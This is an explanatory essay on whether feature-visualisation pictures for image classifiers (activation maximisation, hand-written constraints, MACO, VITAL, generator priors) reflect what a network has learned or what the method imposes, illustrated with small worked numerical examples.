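# Whether explanation methods for image classifiers reveal what a network knows or what the explainer imposes

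## What the question asks

Martinez Pandiani, Lazzari and colleagues (2023), in *Hypericons for interpretability*, trained an image classifier on artworks and advertisements tagged with words such as "freedom", then made pictures meant to show what the classifier had learned about each tag. The picture for freedom resembled the Statue of Liberty. That resemblance may have come from the classifier or from the image generator that drew the final picture.

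An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Its rules come from a training procedure rather than a programmer. The procedure sets a very large number of numerical values, and reading them one by one reveals almost nothing about what the classifier responds to. Explanation methods try to show what it responds to, many of them by producing pictures. A picture is legible if a person can recognise something in it. It is faithful if its content depends on what drives the classifier's output and reports it correctly. The statue is legible, but finding out whether it is also faithful takes more work, starting with what happens inside the classifier.

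### From pixels to class scores

The classifier behind the statue is VGG-16, a convolutional neural network. It takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, or about 150,000 numbers in total. It then does arithmetic on these numbers in stages called layers, and produces eight numbers, one for each of the classes comfort, danger, death, excitement, fitness, freedom, power and safety.

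The basic unit of a layer is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each input by its own number, called a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes its inputs from only one small patch, and neurons at different positions share the same weights, so in effect one small set of weights, called a filter, slides across the whole image.

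A filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 detects edges. On the first three pixels of a row with the brightness values 20, 20, 20, 220 and 220, it gives −20 + 0 + 20 = 0. Moved one pixel to the right, it gives −20 + 0 + 220 = 200, and it gives 200 again one pixel further on. On an evenly grey wall it gives 0 everywhere. Trained networks develop similar filters in their early layers. Later layers apply their filters to the output of earlier ones, and some of their neurons respond to things as complex as wheels or grass.

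The last layer produces the class scores. For one image, the score for freedom is

score(freedom) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

where h₁ to hₙ are the activations that the image causes in the layer before, w₁ to wₙ are the weights for the class freedom, and b is a constant. A further function, the softmax, turns the eight scores into probabilities that add up to one. Scores and probabilities can move separately. Suppose there were only two classes, each with a score of 2, so that each had a probability of 0.5. If the score of one class drops to 0, the probability of the other rises to 0.88, although its own score has not moved. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, makes the same point about pictures: often the easiest way to raise the probability of a class is to make the alternatives unlikely.

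Training sets the network's weights. The network scores an image whose class is already known, a loss function measures the error, and gradient descent shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This takes a great many images, so researchers with a small collection usually start from a network that others have trained on a different task and continue training it on the new one. The earlier training is called pre-training, and the later training is called fine-tuning. Pre-training usually uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard competition set has 1,000 classes, nearly all of them concrete things.

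Martinez Pandiani and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer. In the formula above, h therefore comes entirely from filters learned on ImageNet photographs, and only w and b come from the art and the advertisements. The classifier learned no new filters for freedom, only how to weight features that were useful for telling objects apart. Such features need not be a poor basis for the task. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) takes the success of such reuse as evidence that networks learn more than the quirks of one dataset, which would not carry over to another task.

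### Heat maps and newly made images

Visual explanations come in two kinds. The first, the heat map, marks the regions of an existing image that are said to matter for a class score. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues computed one for the class "freedom" on Eugène Delacroix's painting *Liberty Leading the People* (1830), and the marked area covers the flag and the raised hands. Kumar (2026) points out in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* that heat maps show where a model attends but not what it recognises there. A bright patch over the flag could mean that the model is responding to the colours of the cloth, the diagonal of the pole, or flags as such.

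Feature visualisation makes a new image, typically by starting from random noise and changing the pixels step by step to raise the activation of a chosen neuron or a chosen class score. This optimisation is called activation maximisation. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The method is appealing because it does not depend on what an existing photograph happens to contain. An artwork with a high freedom score may contain a flag, a crowd and a stormy sky, of which perhaps only the flag affects the score. An image built from noise should include the sky only if the sky raises the score. *Feature Visualization* defends the method on this ground, arguing that it separates causes of the network's behaviour from things that merely accompany them.

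Nothing in the bare procedure makes the result look recognizable. Researchers therefore add assumptions about what images look like. These assumptions are called priors, and they bring in content that did not come from the network.

### Depiction and connotation

A painter cannot depict an abstract idea such as freedom in the same way as an object such as a tomato. *Rhetoric of the Image*, by the French critic Roland Barthes (1977), distinguishes an image's literal message, the objects it denotes, from its symbolic message, the meanings those objects connote. Viewers need little more than ordinary perception and some acquaintance with the objects to read the literal message, but they need knowledge of a culture, often a particular one, to read the symbolic message. Barthes used the example of a French advertisement for Panzani pasta, whose tomatoes, pepper and yellow, green and red colouring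 connote "Italianicity". He thought an Italian would barely notice this connotation because it relies on French tourist stereotypes about Italy.

Almost anyone can see that Delacroix's painting shows a woman holding up a flag and striding over fallen bodies at the head of an armed crowd. A viewer who knows no European history would miss most of the painting's connotations: that the woman is Liberty herself and not one of the fighters, that the flag is the tricolour of the French Revolution, and that the scene stands for a people freeing itself. These connotations can also carry over to other settings. Two of the images on which Martinez Pandiani and colleagues tested their classifier rework the painting as a scene from the Hong Kong protests.

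An abstract concept is an awkward class for an image classifier. Photographs of bananas have a shape and a colour in common, but the images that Martinez Pandiani and colleagues collected under "death" include Vasily Vereshchagin's *The Apotheosis of War*, an advertisement for a Panasonic vacuum cleaner and a painting of fish by Paul Klee. Viewers supply the connection between them. The network receives pixels and tags, so it can learn a connotation only to the extent that some object, colour or texture tends to occur with it.

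### What it would mean for the network to know this

People who use these methods often say that a network "knows" what a flag is, or what freedom looks like. A workable definition is that a network "knows" X if its weights encode X and X affects its output on images. Freiesleben proposes a similar test for any part of a model that is supposed to represent a concept. The part must become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction.

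The second condition excludes a lot. A common way to look for a concept is to train a probe, a small additional classifier that tries to read the concept from the activations in some layer. *ICON decomposition* (2026) argues that a probe's success is a misleading measure of what a network relies on, because a probe can give high importance to age or income only because they correlate with the outcome, even when the model doesn't use them. Earlier work reviewed in *Inference Dynamics* (2026) likewise suggests that a probe may accurately read information from a late layer where that information has no function. Information can also affect the output before a probe can easily read it.

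A network's knowledge of a concept may also be spread across many units. Freiesleben reports that in one network a common matching method links up to 37 units to the concept "airplane". In follow-up experiments, removing units reduced performance on a class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He infers, without having measured it, that removing all 37 would probably do little harm, though redundant units might well fail together. These figures are a reason to be careful about treating a picture of a single unit as a picture of what the network knows.

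Now consider the sentence "the classifier has learned that flags mean freedom". It runs together three claims:

- The network responds to flags, so that its freedom score is higher with a flag in the image than without it.
- Flags go with freedom in the training data.
- The network grasps what freedom means.

The claim about response concerns the network, and an experiment can test it. The experimenter paints out the flag, feeds the edited image back to the classifier and compares the class scores, which is called re-scoring. The edit has to be clean, because leftover marks may affect the score. The claim about the training data concerns a set of images and the people who tagged them, and one can check it by counting, without running the network. In this case, an image tagged only "america" would count as an example of freedom before any network had processed it, because the freedom class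 included images that matched any of the words "america", "freedom" and "liberty". Martinez Pandiani and colleagues inherited this grouping from earlier work on advertisements, parts of which they call "decidedly Western-oriented".

A network may not respond to a feature that is associated with a label in the data, since it may rely on other cues. It may also respond to something that has no sensible association with the label. Freiesleben recounts that noise too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. In some cases the association is real and the network responds to it, but nobody would call this understanding, as with the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

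Whether a network could grasp a meaning depends on what it takes to have a concept. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) chooses an undemanding definition so as not to exclude networks from the start. He defines concepts as fairly stable but revisable representations with at least a minimal semantic content, which their possessor can combine in new ways and use when the thing represented is not in view. He borrows the example of a dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, which suggests that it can apply different concepts to the same animal. Even by this standard, Boge grants networks only "functional concept proxies", internal structures that function like concepts much of the time but fail in ways that show they are not concepts.

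Freiesleben is more generous. He asks whether a system can identify fairly competently what falls under a concept and do the tasks the concept serves, and he thinks it likely that networks learn some human concepts, along with others that no human uses. Part of the disagreement is over the word "concept". Who is right may not matter much for tomatoes or wheels, but it matters for freedom, because the connotation is what the classifier is supposed to have learned, and a network that only sorts images into eight classes never has to combine freedom with anything else. A picture cannot show whether a network has the concept, because a network that had merely tied a crown and a torch to a tag could yield the same statue as one that understood liberty, if one existed. A picture can directly support at most the claim about response, and only if what it shows comes from the network.

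### Where content can enter a picture

Between the training images and the viewer there are seven places where the content of a picture can come in, roughly in this order:

1. The weights. They carry whatever pre-training and fine-tuning left in them, including the habits of the people who tagged the images. This is the only entry on the list that belongs to the network.
2. The objective, meaning the number that the optimisation raises. A single neuron, a whole channel (one filter's activations at all positions), a class score and a probability can each give a different picture from the same weights.
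3. Constraints written by hand, for instance a penalty on sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. They suppress noise, and they suppress any fine texture to which the network really does respond.
4. The generator, a separate network trained to produce realistic images. *Feature Visualization* observes that a learned prior of this kind gives the most photorealistic results, but that it may then be unclear what came from the model and what from the prior.
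5. The prompt, a text that steers the generator. In one of their two set-ups Martinez Pandiani and colleagues gave the generator Stable Diffusion the name of the class as its prompt. A generator of this type can draw something for the word "freedom" with no classifier attached.
6. Human selection. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues tried combinations of settings for the optimisation and picked the best by looking at the results, which tends to favour legible pictures. Freiesleben notes that the starting image, the objective and the random seed can all change which concept a viewer finds.
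7. Human reading. Barthes held that every image has several possible meanings and that a caption anchors one of them. Faced with a plate of food in an advertisement, he could hesitate over the shapes until the caption named rice, tuna and mushrooms. The word "freedom" under a blurred upright figure can do the same for a statue, and Freiesleben adds that people who look at such images are already inclined to find human concepts in them.

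## Making an image that raises a class score, and the constraints written by hand

In a survey of activation maximisation, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the plain form of the procedure. For a class score it runs as follows:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run the network on the image and record the class score.
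3. Compute the gradient of the score in the pixels. This is a list with one number per pixel value, giving how fast the score would change if that value rose slightly.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the score passes a threshold or after a fixed number of rounds.

If a_c(x) stands for the score of class c on the image x, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a_c(xₜ)/∂xₜ

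where ε is a step size that the researcher picks by trial. Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced the method under this name in 2009. The idea behind it comes from neuroscience. In a classic experiment of the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat many images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at a certain angle. They had to search through a stock of images, whereas a researcher with access to a network's weights can compute which way to change the image.

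Followed to the letter, the procedure disappoints. Nguyen and colleagues ran it on CaffeNet, a network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, to raise the score for "bell pepper". The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise. In practice, researchers therefore maximise

a_c(x) − R(x)

where R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image departs from what they think an image should look like. The network supplies a_c and the researchers supply R.

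### Why the bare result looks like noise

The procedure adjusts each of the roughly 150,000 values in an image separately. Suppose moving one value by a single brightness step changes the score by only 0.001. If these effects add up, moving every value one step in its favourable direction raises the score by 150, although the change is too faint to see. The favourable direction for one pixel may have little to do with that of its neighbour. The objective does not favour one large pepper over many unrelated small changes, and the small changes are easier to reach.

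The resulting image is also unlike anything in the training set. In photographs, neighbouring pixels mostly resemble each other, and coarse patterns are much stronger than fine ones. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, studied images made for the 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Even with the constraints that were standard by 2017, these images had far more of their energy in fine patterns than ImageNet photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG. The network was trained on photographs, so no training example had corrected the scores it gives to noise. A high score for such an image is a fact about the network, but it may reveal little about how the network handles photographs. Evans (2019),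 in *Sensory Optimization*, compares feature visualisations to the superstimuli of animal research, which are simplified objects that provoke a stronger response than the real thing.

The noise partly reflects a real property of ordinary networks, so a constraint that removes it also removes some accurate information about the network. Fel and colleagues connect the noise with the sensitivity of ordinary networks to tiny, deliberately misleading changes in an image, and note that it is rarer in networks trained to resist such changes. Evans shows pictures from one of these more robust networks in which dogs, birds and insects are recognisable. The starting images for these pictures came from a distribution fitted to training photographs, so outside information also helped shape them.

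### What each constraint adds

The simplest penalty is on the size of the pixel values, measured from mid-grey, for example R(x) = ½Σxᵢ². Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman used a penalty of this sort in 2013. It discourages extreme pixel values. Without it, the procedure can often raise a score just by increasing contrast. The penalty does not depend on how the pixels are arranged, so it still allows noise of modest contrast.

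Total variation depends on how pixels are arranged, because it adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Aravindh Mahendran and Vedaldi used it in 2015 to get smoother pictures. It penalises noise, but also every real edge. Blurring the image slightly in each round has a similar effect, and Fel and colleagues object to both methods because they suppress genuine fine features along with the noise. Mike Tyka and Audun Øygard used gentler methods. Tyka replaced the blur with a filter that leaves strong edges alone, and Øygard blurred the gradient instead of the image, so that a fine pattern can still build up if successive rounds reinforce it.

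Jitter shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before computing the gradient in each round. Over many rounds, this maximises the average score across the altered copies, which disfavours patterns that raise the score only when every pixel is exactly in place. Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka used jitter in 2015 for DeepDream, the program that made dogs' heads appear in photographs.

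The 2017 article *Feature Visualization* combined such transformations with a change in what the program adjusts. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light to stripes one pixel wide. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. A Fourier parameterisation stores the image as a list of waves and adjusts these instead of the pixels:

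x = F⁻¹(w · z)

Here z holds the adjustable numbers, w is a fixed weight for each wave, larger for coarse waves than for fine ones, and F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels. The weights affect how fast each wave changes. In plain gradient ascent, a wave with weight 10 changes 100 times as much per round as a wave with weight 1 and the same gradient, because the weight enters once in the gradient of z and again when z becomes an image. Every image remains possible and there is no penalty term, but the weights change which of many high-scoring images the procedure reaches, because coarse shapes develop before fine noise.

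Other constraints draw on real images directly. Some researchers matched the colours of small patches to those in a dataset. Others started from an average of training images, or confined most of the changes to the centre. Nguyen and colleagues note that even with these constraints, an image for "bell pepper" often shows scattered pieces of pepper and no whole one. They leave open what this means. The same image could result if the network has learned only local signs of a pepper, such as shiny green skin, or if it has learned the whole shape but the procedure can add another patch of skin more easily than it can assemble a whole pepper.

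### A picture with two pixels

An invented classifier with only two pixels shows how a penalty can change what a picture appears to report. Let x₁ be the left pixel and x₂ the right pixel, with 0 for mid-grey, positive values for brighter and negative values for darker. The class score is

a(x) = 3x₁ − x₂

A bright left pixel counts for the class, and a bright right pixel counts against it. Without a penalty the procedure would brighten the left pixel and darken the right one forever. With the size penalty the objective is

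3x₁ − x₂ − ½(x₁² + x₂²)

At the maximum, the slope in each pixel is zero, so 3 − x₁ = 0 and −1 − x₂ = 0. The best image is (3, −1), and its class score is 9 + 1 = 10. This image is faithful because it is bright where brightness raises the score and dark where brightness lowers it.

Now subtract a smoothness penalty as well, 2.25(x₁ − x₂)². The conditions become

3 − x₁ − 4.5(x₁ − x₂) = 0
−1 − x₂ + 4.5(x₁ − x₂) = 0

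Adding them gives x₁ + x₂ = 2. Subtracting the lower from the upper gives 4 − 10(x₁ − x₂) = 0, so the pixels differ by 0.4. The best image is now (1.2, 0.8), with a class score of 3.6 − 0.8 = 2.8.

Both pixels are bright. A viewer would conclude that a bright right pixel is evidence for the class, although it lowers the class score. The brightness has spread from the left pixel because the penalty makes neighbouring pixels alike. Re-scoring the image with the right pixel set back to mid-grey reveals the error, because the class score rises from 2.8 to 3.6.

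Jitter can do the same without any smoothness penalty. If a random shift swaps the two pixels half of the time, the average score is

½(3x₁ − x₂) + ½(3x₂ − x₁) = x₁ + x₂

and with the size penalty the best image is (1, 1), which scores 2. By averaging over positions, jitter has removed the one thing this network cares about, which is where the bright pixel is.

This example doesn't show how often such reversals happen in real pictures, where the penalties are usually tuned to keep the score high. But it counts against a claim by Fel and colleagues, who call hand-constrained visualisations faithful because they depend only on the model under study, unlike those made with a trained generator. The images (3, −1), (1.2, 0.8) and (1, 1) all come from the same model and differ only because of the constraints.

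### MACO: natural magnitudes, free phases

By 2017 the usual recipe for VGG networks involved about a dozen kinds of transformation. Fel and colleagues found that on newer networks no number of transformations kept the fine noise out. Their own method, MACO (magnitude-constrained optimisation), replaces the soft preference for coarse waves with a fixed rule. They compute the average magnitude of every wave over ImageNet photographs, once, and give exactly those magnitudes to every picture. Only the phases φ remain adjustable:

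maximise over φ the average of a_c(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})))

where r is the list of average magnitudes and τ is a random transformation. Two transformations suffice, a crop to about a quarter of the image and some added noise.

Outside information enters through the magnitudes r, which come from photographs, and through the decision to fix magnitudes rather than phases. Fel and colleagues justify that decision with experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly by phase. The network still has considerable influence over the picture, because natural magnitudes with random phases produce something like clouds. Any object in a MACO picture must therefore come from the phases, which follow the network's gradient. However, the fixed magnitudes give every class the same amount of fine pattern, whether its score rewards fine stripes or open sky. Fel and colleagues concede that a picture may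 have to leave the natural range to reveal an accidental feature that a network relies on.

The MACO paper scored 500 pictures per network in three ways and compared them with pictures from the 2017 Fourier method and an older method that works on pixels. MACO's pictures were closer to real photographs of the class, both individually and as a set, as measured by networks' features. Six other classifiers also gave them the intended label more often, 48 to 97% of the time depending on the pair of networks, compared with 20 to 64% for the Fourier method. All three scores reward resemblance to the class, so an ordinary photograph of a shark would do very well on them but reveal nothing about the network being explained.

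A study with 174 participants tested whether these pictures help people predict the network. Participants guessed which of two copies of a photograph, each with different parts covered, activated an output unit more strongly. Those who had first seen MACO's pictures for that unit guessed better than those who had seen the Fourier pictures. The Fourier group did not differ significantly from a group that had seen no pictures. MACO's more legible pictures therefore also helped people predict the network somewhat better.

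Fel and colleagues removed parts of MACO one at a time, and the class score rose with each removal. On one vision transformer, the average score for MACO's pictures rose from about 5 to 8.2 without the random crops, and to 11.7 without the added noise as well, while the pictures became steadily less like photographs. The Fourier method's score rose from 3.2 to 12.4 without its transformations. If the figures are comparable across the two methods, fixing the magnitudes lowers the score only a little, and most of the loss comes from the transformations, which people tend to regard as a harmless technicality.

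### VITAL: the statistics of chosen photographs

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, record how strongly 50 randomly chosen training photographs of a class activate each channel in several layers. They then change an initially random image until its activations have the same distribution, instead of maximising the class score.

The comparison works by sorting. Suppose a channel has only four positions, and two reference photographs activate it with strengths 0, 8, 1, 3 and 2, 0, 6, 1. Sorted, these are 0, 1, 3, 8 and 0, 1, 2, 6, which average to 0, 1, 2.5, 7. Suppose the picture in progress has activations 5, 6, 4, 5.5, because the same motif repeats all over it. The strongest position receives the target 7, the next 2.5, then 1, then 0, so the targets in the original order are 1, 7, 0, 2.5. The loss is the mean squared distance between the activations and their targets, and following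 its gradient keeps the motif at one position and removes it from the others. The loss doesn't constrain where in the picture the motif ends up. Small penalties on size and total variation remain.

Görgün and colleagues report results for ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network. CLIP is a separate network trained to match images with descriptions. FID measures the distance between the features of the pictures and those of real photographs, so a lower score means they are closer.

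| Pictures | ResNet50 chooses the intended class | CLIP chooses the intended class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

DeepInversion is an earlier method that raises the class score and also uses feature statistics. The low figures for MACO show that raising one class score does not always make it the highest. A MACO picture made for "Maltese dog" got the labels "silky terrier" and "coral reef". Nguyen and colleagues had earlier described a milder case, in which an image made for "hartebeest", an antelope, also strongly activates "impala".

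People also found VITAL's pictures easier to read. When 58 volunteers described pictures without being told the class, their words were clearly closer to the class name for VITAL's pictures than for MACO's or DeepInversion's. Another 42 people did the task with the covered photographs, and for inner neurons they chose correctly in 95.2% of cases with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. Görgün and colleagues give no figure for people who did the task without the pictures, so it is hard to tell how much of this accuracy comes from the pictures and how much from the photographs.

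The FID figures are partly circular, since VITAL optimises something close to what FID measures. More seriously, the loss in VITAL's standard form for classes includes neither the class score nor the weights that produce it. The class affects the image only through the choice of photographs. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned only the last layer of their classifier. If VITAL were applied to the earlier layers, it would match fifty images tagged "freedom", and deleting everything the classifier had learned about freedom would not change the picture.

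An experiment in the supplement to *VITAL* supports the same conclusion. Görgün and colleagues added images from outside the class to the reference photographs. With 20 such images, CLIP recognised the class in 47.3% of the generated pictures, down from 66.6%, while ResNet50 still chose the intended class for 99.9% of them. The content of the pictures had changed with the references, though the network and the class were the same, and ResNet50's choice of class did not reveal the change. In a preliminary trial with reference photographs chosen regardless of class, the generated pictures lost all coherence.

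As a partial remedy, used by default for inner neurons, Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit under study. This takes the later weights into account again. Grass may appear in most photographs that activate a neuron for birds' beaks, but if it contributes nothing to the neuron's activation, the weighting reduces its influence on the picture. For the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the weighted picture shows only the cap and the colour of the spores, whereas the unweighted one also shows the stem. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between what people can interpret and what the model uses, and their standard class pictures favour what people can interpret.

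### Many images for one neuron

Different images can also activate a unit equally, which a single picture does not show. In the two-pixel example, (3, −1), (4, 2) and (5, 5) all have a class score of 10, so the penalty determines which one is selected. The size penalty selects (3, −1) because it is the smallest. A smoothness penalty alone would select (5, 5) because its two pixels are equally bright.

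In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) looked for such alternatives systematically. They optimised a batch of images together, rewarding high activation, naturalness as rated by a separate model of photographs, and distance between the two most similar images in the batch. They increased the reward for distance until the average activation was about to fall below 90% of its maximum. In one layer of VGG-19, with 256 units, this made the most similar pair at least twice as different as before, and up to 100 times as different for some units. Units in a copy of the network with random weights allowed much less variety, so the tolerance comes from training, not from the architecture.

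Repeating the ordinary procedure from new random noise had not revealed this variety, because it tends to produce much the same image each time. Cadena and colleagues explain why with a model of a cell that responds to stripes in any position. The cell responds slightly more to one position, so activation maximisation keeps finding that one, although every other position gives more than 80% of the maximum response. The image correctly shows what excites the cell most, but it misses the cell's most important property, that position hardly affects its response. In VGG-19 they found units that respond to a texture in any position, and others that respond to a shape only in a particular place but still respond when its colour and size change.

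In a network's higher layers, a single unit can respond to different kinds of object. Nguyen and colleagues mention a unit in CaffeNet that responds to both human and lion faces, and Görgün and colleagues found a channel in ResNet50 that responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies. A single image for "freedom" that resembles a statue therefore doesn't show whether flags, crowds or birds would raise the score just as much. Cadena and colleagues' method for generating diverse images also imposes constraints, and they chose both the strength of the naturalness term and the 90% threshold by looking at the results.

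### Starting from a photograph

Another way to get variety is to start from a real image instead of noise. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that raises a chosen activation while a penalty keeps the image close to the original:

maximise a(x) − λ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖

Here x₀ is the photograph and f gives the activations in some layer of the network. The same random transformations apply to both images. The picture drifts far from the photograph when λ is zero and hardly changes when λ is very large. A penalty on pixels gives faint patterns all over the image, one on an early layer mostly strengthens details that are already there, and one on a late layer allows new objects to appear everywhere.

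This can explain particular mistakes. When a network labelled a photograph of a barber shop as a truck, raising the truck score turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. But the method also adds features of the target class when the network detected none in the photograph. For example, it painted parts of a school bus onto an iguana when the target was "school bus", one of the classes that the photograph suppressed most. *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends using a heat map to hide the regions that did not contribute to the activation in the original photograph.

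In a small test, people predicted which of two photographs would activate a unit. They were right 58.4% of the time after seeing accentuated images, 55.9% after seeing real photographs that activate the unit, and 50.3%, about chance, after seeing nothing. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation, but each average has a standard error of about five points, twice the gap between the accentuated images and the real photographs.

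### Keeping what people can read

Researchers have mostly kept constraints because the pictures looked better. Nguyen and colleagues openly acknowledge this, arguing that an unrecognisable image does little to explain a unit, so the search should stay among images that people can interpret. They compare seven methods and call the verdict subjective. If a network told fur from fabric partly by a pattern too fine for people to notice, every hand-written constraint described above would weaken that pattern or make it less likely to appear, and researchers would count its disappearance as progress. After some years of such selection, the surviving methods would make networks appear to rely on features that people recognise, whether or not they did.

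The usual reply is that nobody can inspect a network without a constraint, and I think it is right as far as it goes.

 

The bare procedure has constraints too. Its noise depends on the starting image, the step size, the stopping point and the decision to adjust pixels instead of waves. The set of all possible images also may not be the right place to search. People use classifiers on photographs and artworks, so it is reasonable to ask what raises a score among images of roughly that kind. Hand-written constraints still leave the network plenty of influence over the content. Evans points out that DeepDream fills its images with dogs when the network was trained on ImageNet, which includes 120 dog breeds, and with arches and windows when it was trained on a collection of places.

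This justifies using some constraint, but not choosing the one that produces the most pleasing pictures. A researcher can fix the constraints before seeing any results, report how much each one lowers the score, and repeat the procedure with constraints that favour different kinds of image. In the two-pixel example, the left pixel is bright under the size penalty, the smoothness penalty and jitter. The right pixel is dark under the size penalty alone and bright when either of the others is added, so its brightness is not evidence about the network.

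## When a trained generator supplies the image

A hand-written penalty can make neighbouring pixels similar, but nobody knows how to write one that ensures a bell pepper has a single stem. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced such rules with a generator, a second network already trained on photographs to produce realistic images. Their pictures look far more natural than the earlier ones. But a generator can add whole objects to a picture, while a blur or smoothness penalty only distorts what is already there.

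### Searching the input of a generator

A generator of this type takes in a list of numbers, called a code, and produces an image. Two of the team, Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox, had trained this one to rebuild photographs from CaffeNet's activations. The code for each photograph was the 4,096 activations it produced in one of CaffeNet's late layers. The rebuilt image had to match the original both in its pixels and in the features that a comparison network computed from it. It also had to fool a discriminator, a network that learned at the same time to tell rebuilt images from real ones.

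With the generator finished, activation maximisation searches for a code instead of an image:

1. The generator turns a code y into an image G(y).
2. The classifier computes the class score of that image.
3. The program computes the gradient of the score in the pixels, as before, and passes it back through the generator. This gives the rate at which the score would change with each number in the code.
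4. The program shifts the code slightly in the favourable direction and returns to step 1. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

The quantity to maximise is

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

where a is the class score and the second term is a small penalty on the size of the code, with λ = 0.005. Nguyen and colleagues also kept every number in the code within a range computed from real photographs, which improved the pictures considerably.

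Step 3 explains why the noise disappears. By the chain rule, the gradient in the code is

∂a/∂y = Jᵀ · ∂a/∂x

where J is a table of how much each pixel value changes when each number in the code changes. The pixel gradient ∂a/∂x may still favour fine speckle over the whole image. If no number in the code produces speckle, multiplying by Jᵀ leaves almost nothing of it. The search no longer adjusts about 150,000 pixel values independently. It has 4,096 controls, each of which changes many pixels together in ways that occur in photographs.

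The resulting pictures often show one complete object, such as a single table lamp in the middle of the image. Earlier pictures had left open whether a classifier learns whole objects or only local signs of them, and Nguyen and colleagues took the new ones as evidence that CaffeNet had learned global structure. But the wholeness of an object depends at least partly on the generator. When they studied the same CaffeNet with four generators, each trained to undo a different one of its layers, codes from the two earlier layers gave repeated fragments and codes from the two later layers gave coherent objects. Their explanation is that a number in an early-layer code controls only a small patch, so the search has to settle patch by patch whether the image will hold one robin or four. The network under study also matters, since networks they trained on cut-up photographs yielded pictures of cut-up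 objects.

The choice of generator also affects comparisons between networks. The pictures were best for CaffeNet, the network that the generator had been trained to invert. They were worse for GoogLeNet and worse again for a 50-layer ResNet, even though the ResNet's top five guesses included the right class 93.3% of the time, against 88.9% for GoogLeNet. Nguyen and colleagues mention the depth of these networks as another possible cause. A viewer who judged the three networks by their pictures would wrongly conclude that CaffeNet recognized objects best. The generator was also poor at producing the faces of people and animals, so a neuron that responds to faces would look less specific than it is.

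In their later survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe all such methods as combining two models, one of what images look like (the prior) and one of which class an image belongs to (the classifier). Each round of the search takes a step towards images that the classifier assigns to the class and a step towards images that are typical in general. Some versions add a little random noise for variety. Nguyen and colleagues concede that when the prior is powerful, its contribution is hard to tell apart from the classifier's.

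### The flag and the statue

Describe an image by two numbers, x₁ for how much flag it contains and x₂ for how much statue, both measured from the average image. The class score for freedom is

a·x = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂

Let the generator's idea of a typical image be a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in two dimensions, with covariance S. This is a table with the variances of flag and statue on its diagonal and their covariance off it. With both variances set to 1, the covariance equals the correlation. Up to a constant, the logarithm of an image's probability is −½xᵀS⁻¹x, so the search maximises

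a·x − ½xᵀS⁻¹x

At the maximum the slope is zero, which gives a − S⁻¹x = 0, and therefore

x = Sa

The best image is the network's weights, a, multiplied by the generator's covariance, S. If the network responds only to flags, then a = (1, 0). If flags and statues have a correlation of 0.8 in the generator, S has the rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and the best image is (1, 0.8). This image includes a large statue beside the flag, although the class score does not depend on statues. With the same network and a correlation of 0, the best image is (1, 0), which has no statue.

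The same result follows from a search over codes. Suppose one control adds a full flag and 0.8 of a statue, and a second adds 0.6 of a statue and no flag. Independent controls of this kind produce exactly the correlation of 0.8. The first control raises the score, so the search turns it up to 1. The second doesn't affect the score, so the penalty keeps it at 0, and the statue stays in the image. Removing the statue would require turning the second control down to −1.33, which would increase the penalty without raising the score.

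Weakening the prior does not help, because it scales the flag and the statue equally. At half the strength, the best image is (2, 1.6), twice as much of each. A statue can appear even when it lowers the network's score for the class. With a = (1, −0.5), the best image is (0.6, 0.3), which scores 0.45 but would score 0.6 without the statue. At a correlation of 0.8, the statue vanishes only if its weight is −0.8, so an image with no statue would come from a network that responds strongly and negatively to statues.

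Real generators and classifiers are not linear, so the numbers do not carry over to them. The mechanism should still apply wherever a generator has learned that two things occur together and the class score depends on only one of them. This undermines the argument that a picture made from scratch contains only what raises the score. Nguyen and colleagues reason that if grass appears in a picture made to activate the lawn-mower neuron, one can be more confident that the neuron responds to grass. But their generator learned from ImageNet, where lawn mowers presumably often stand on grass, so it may have added the grass whether or not the neuron responds to it.

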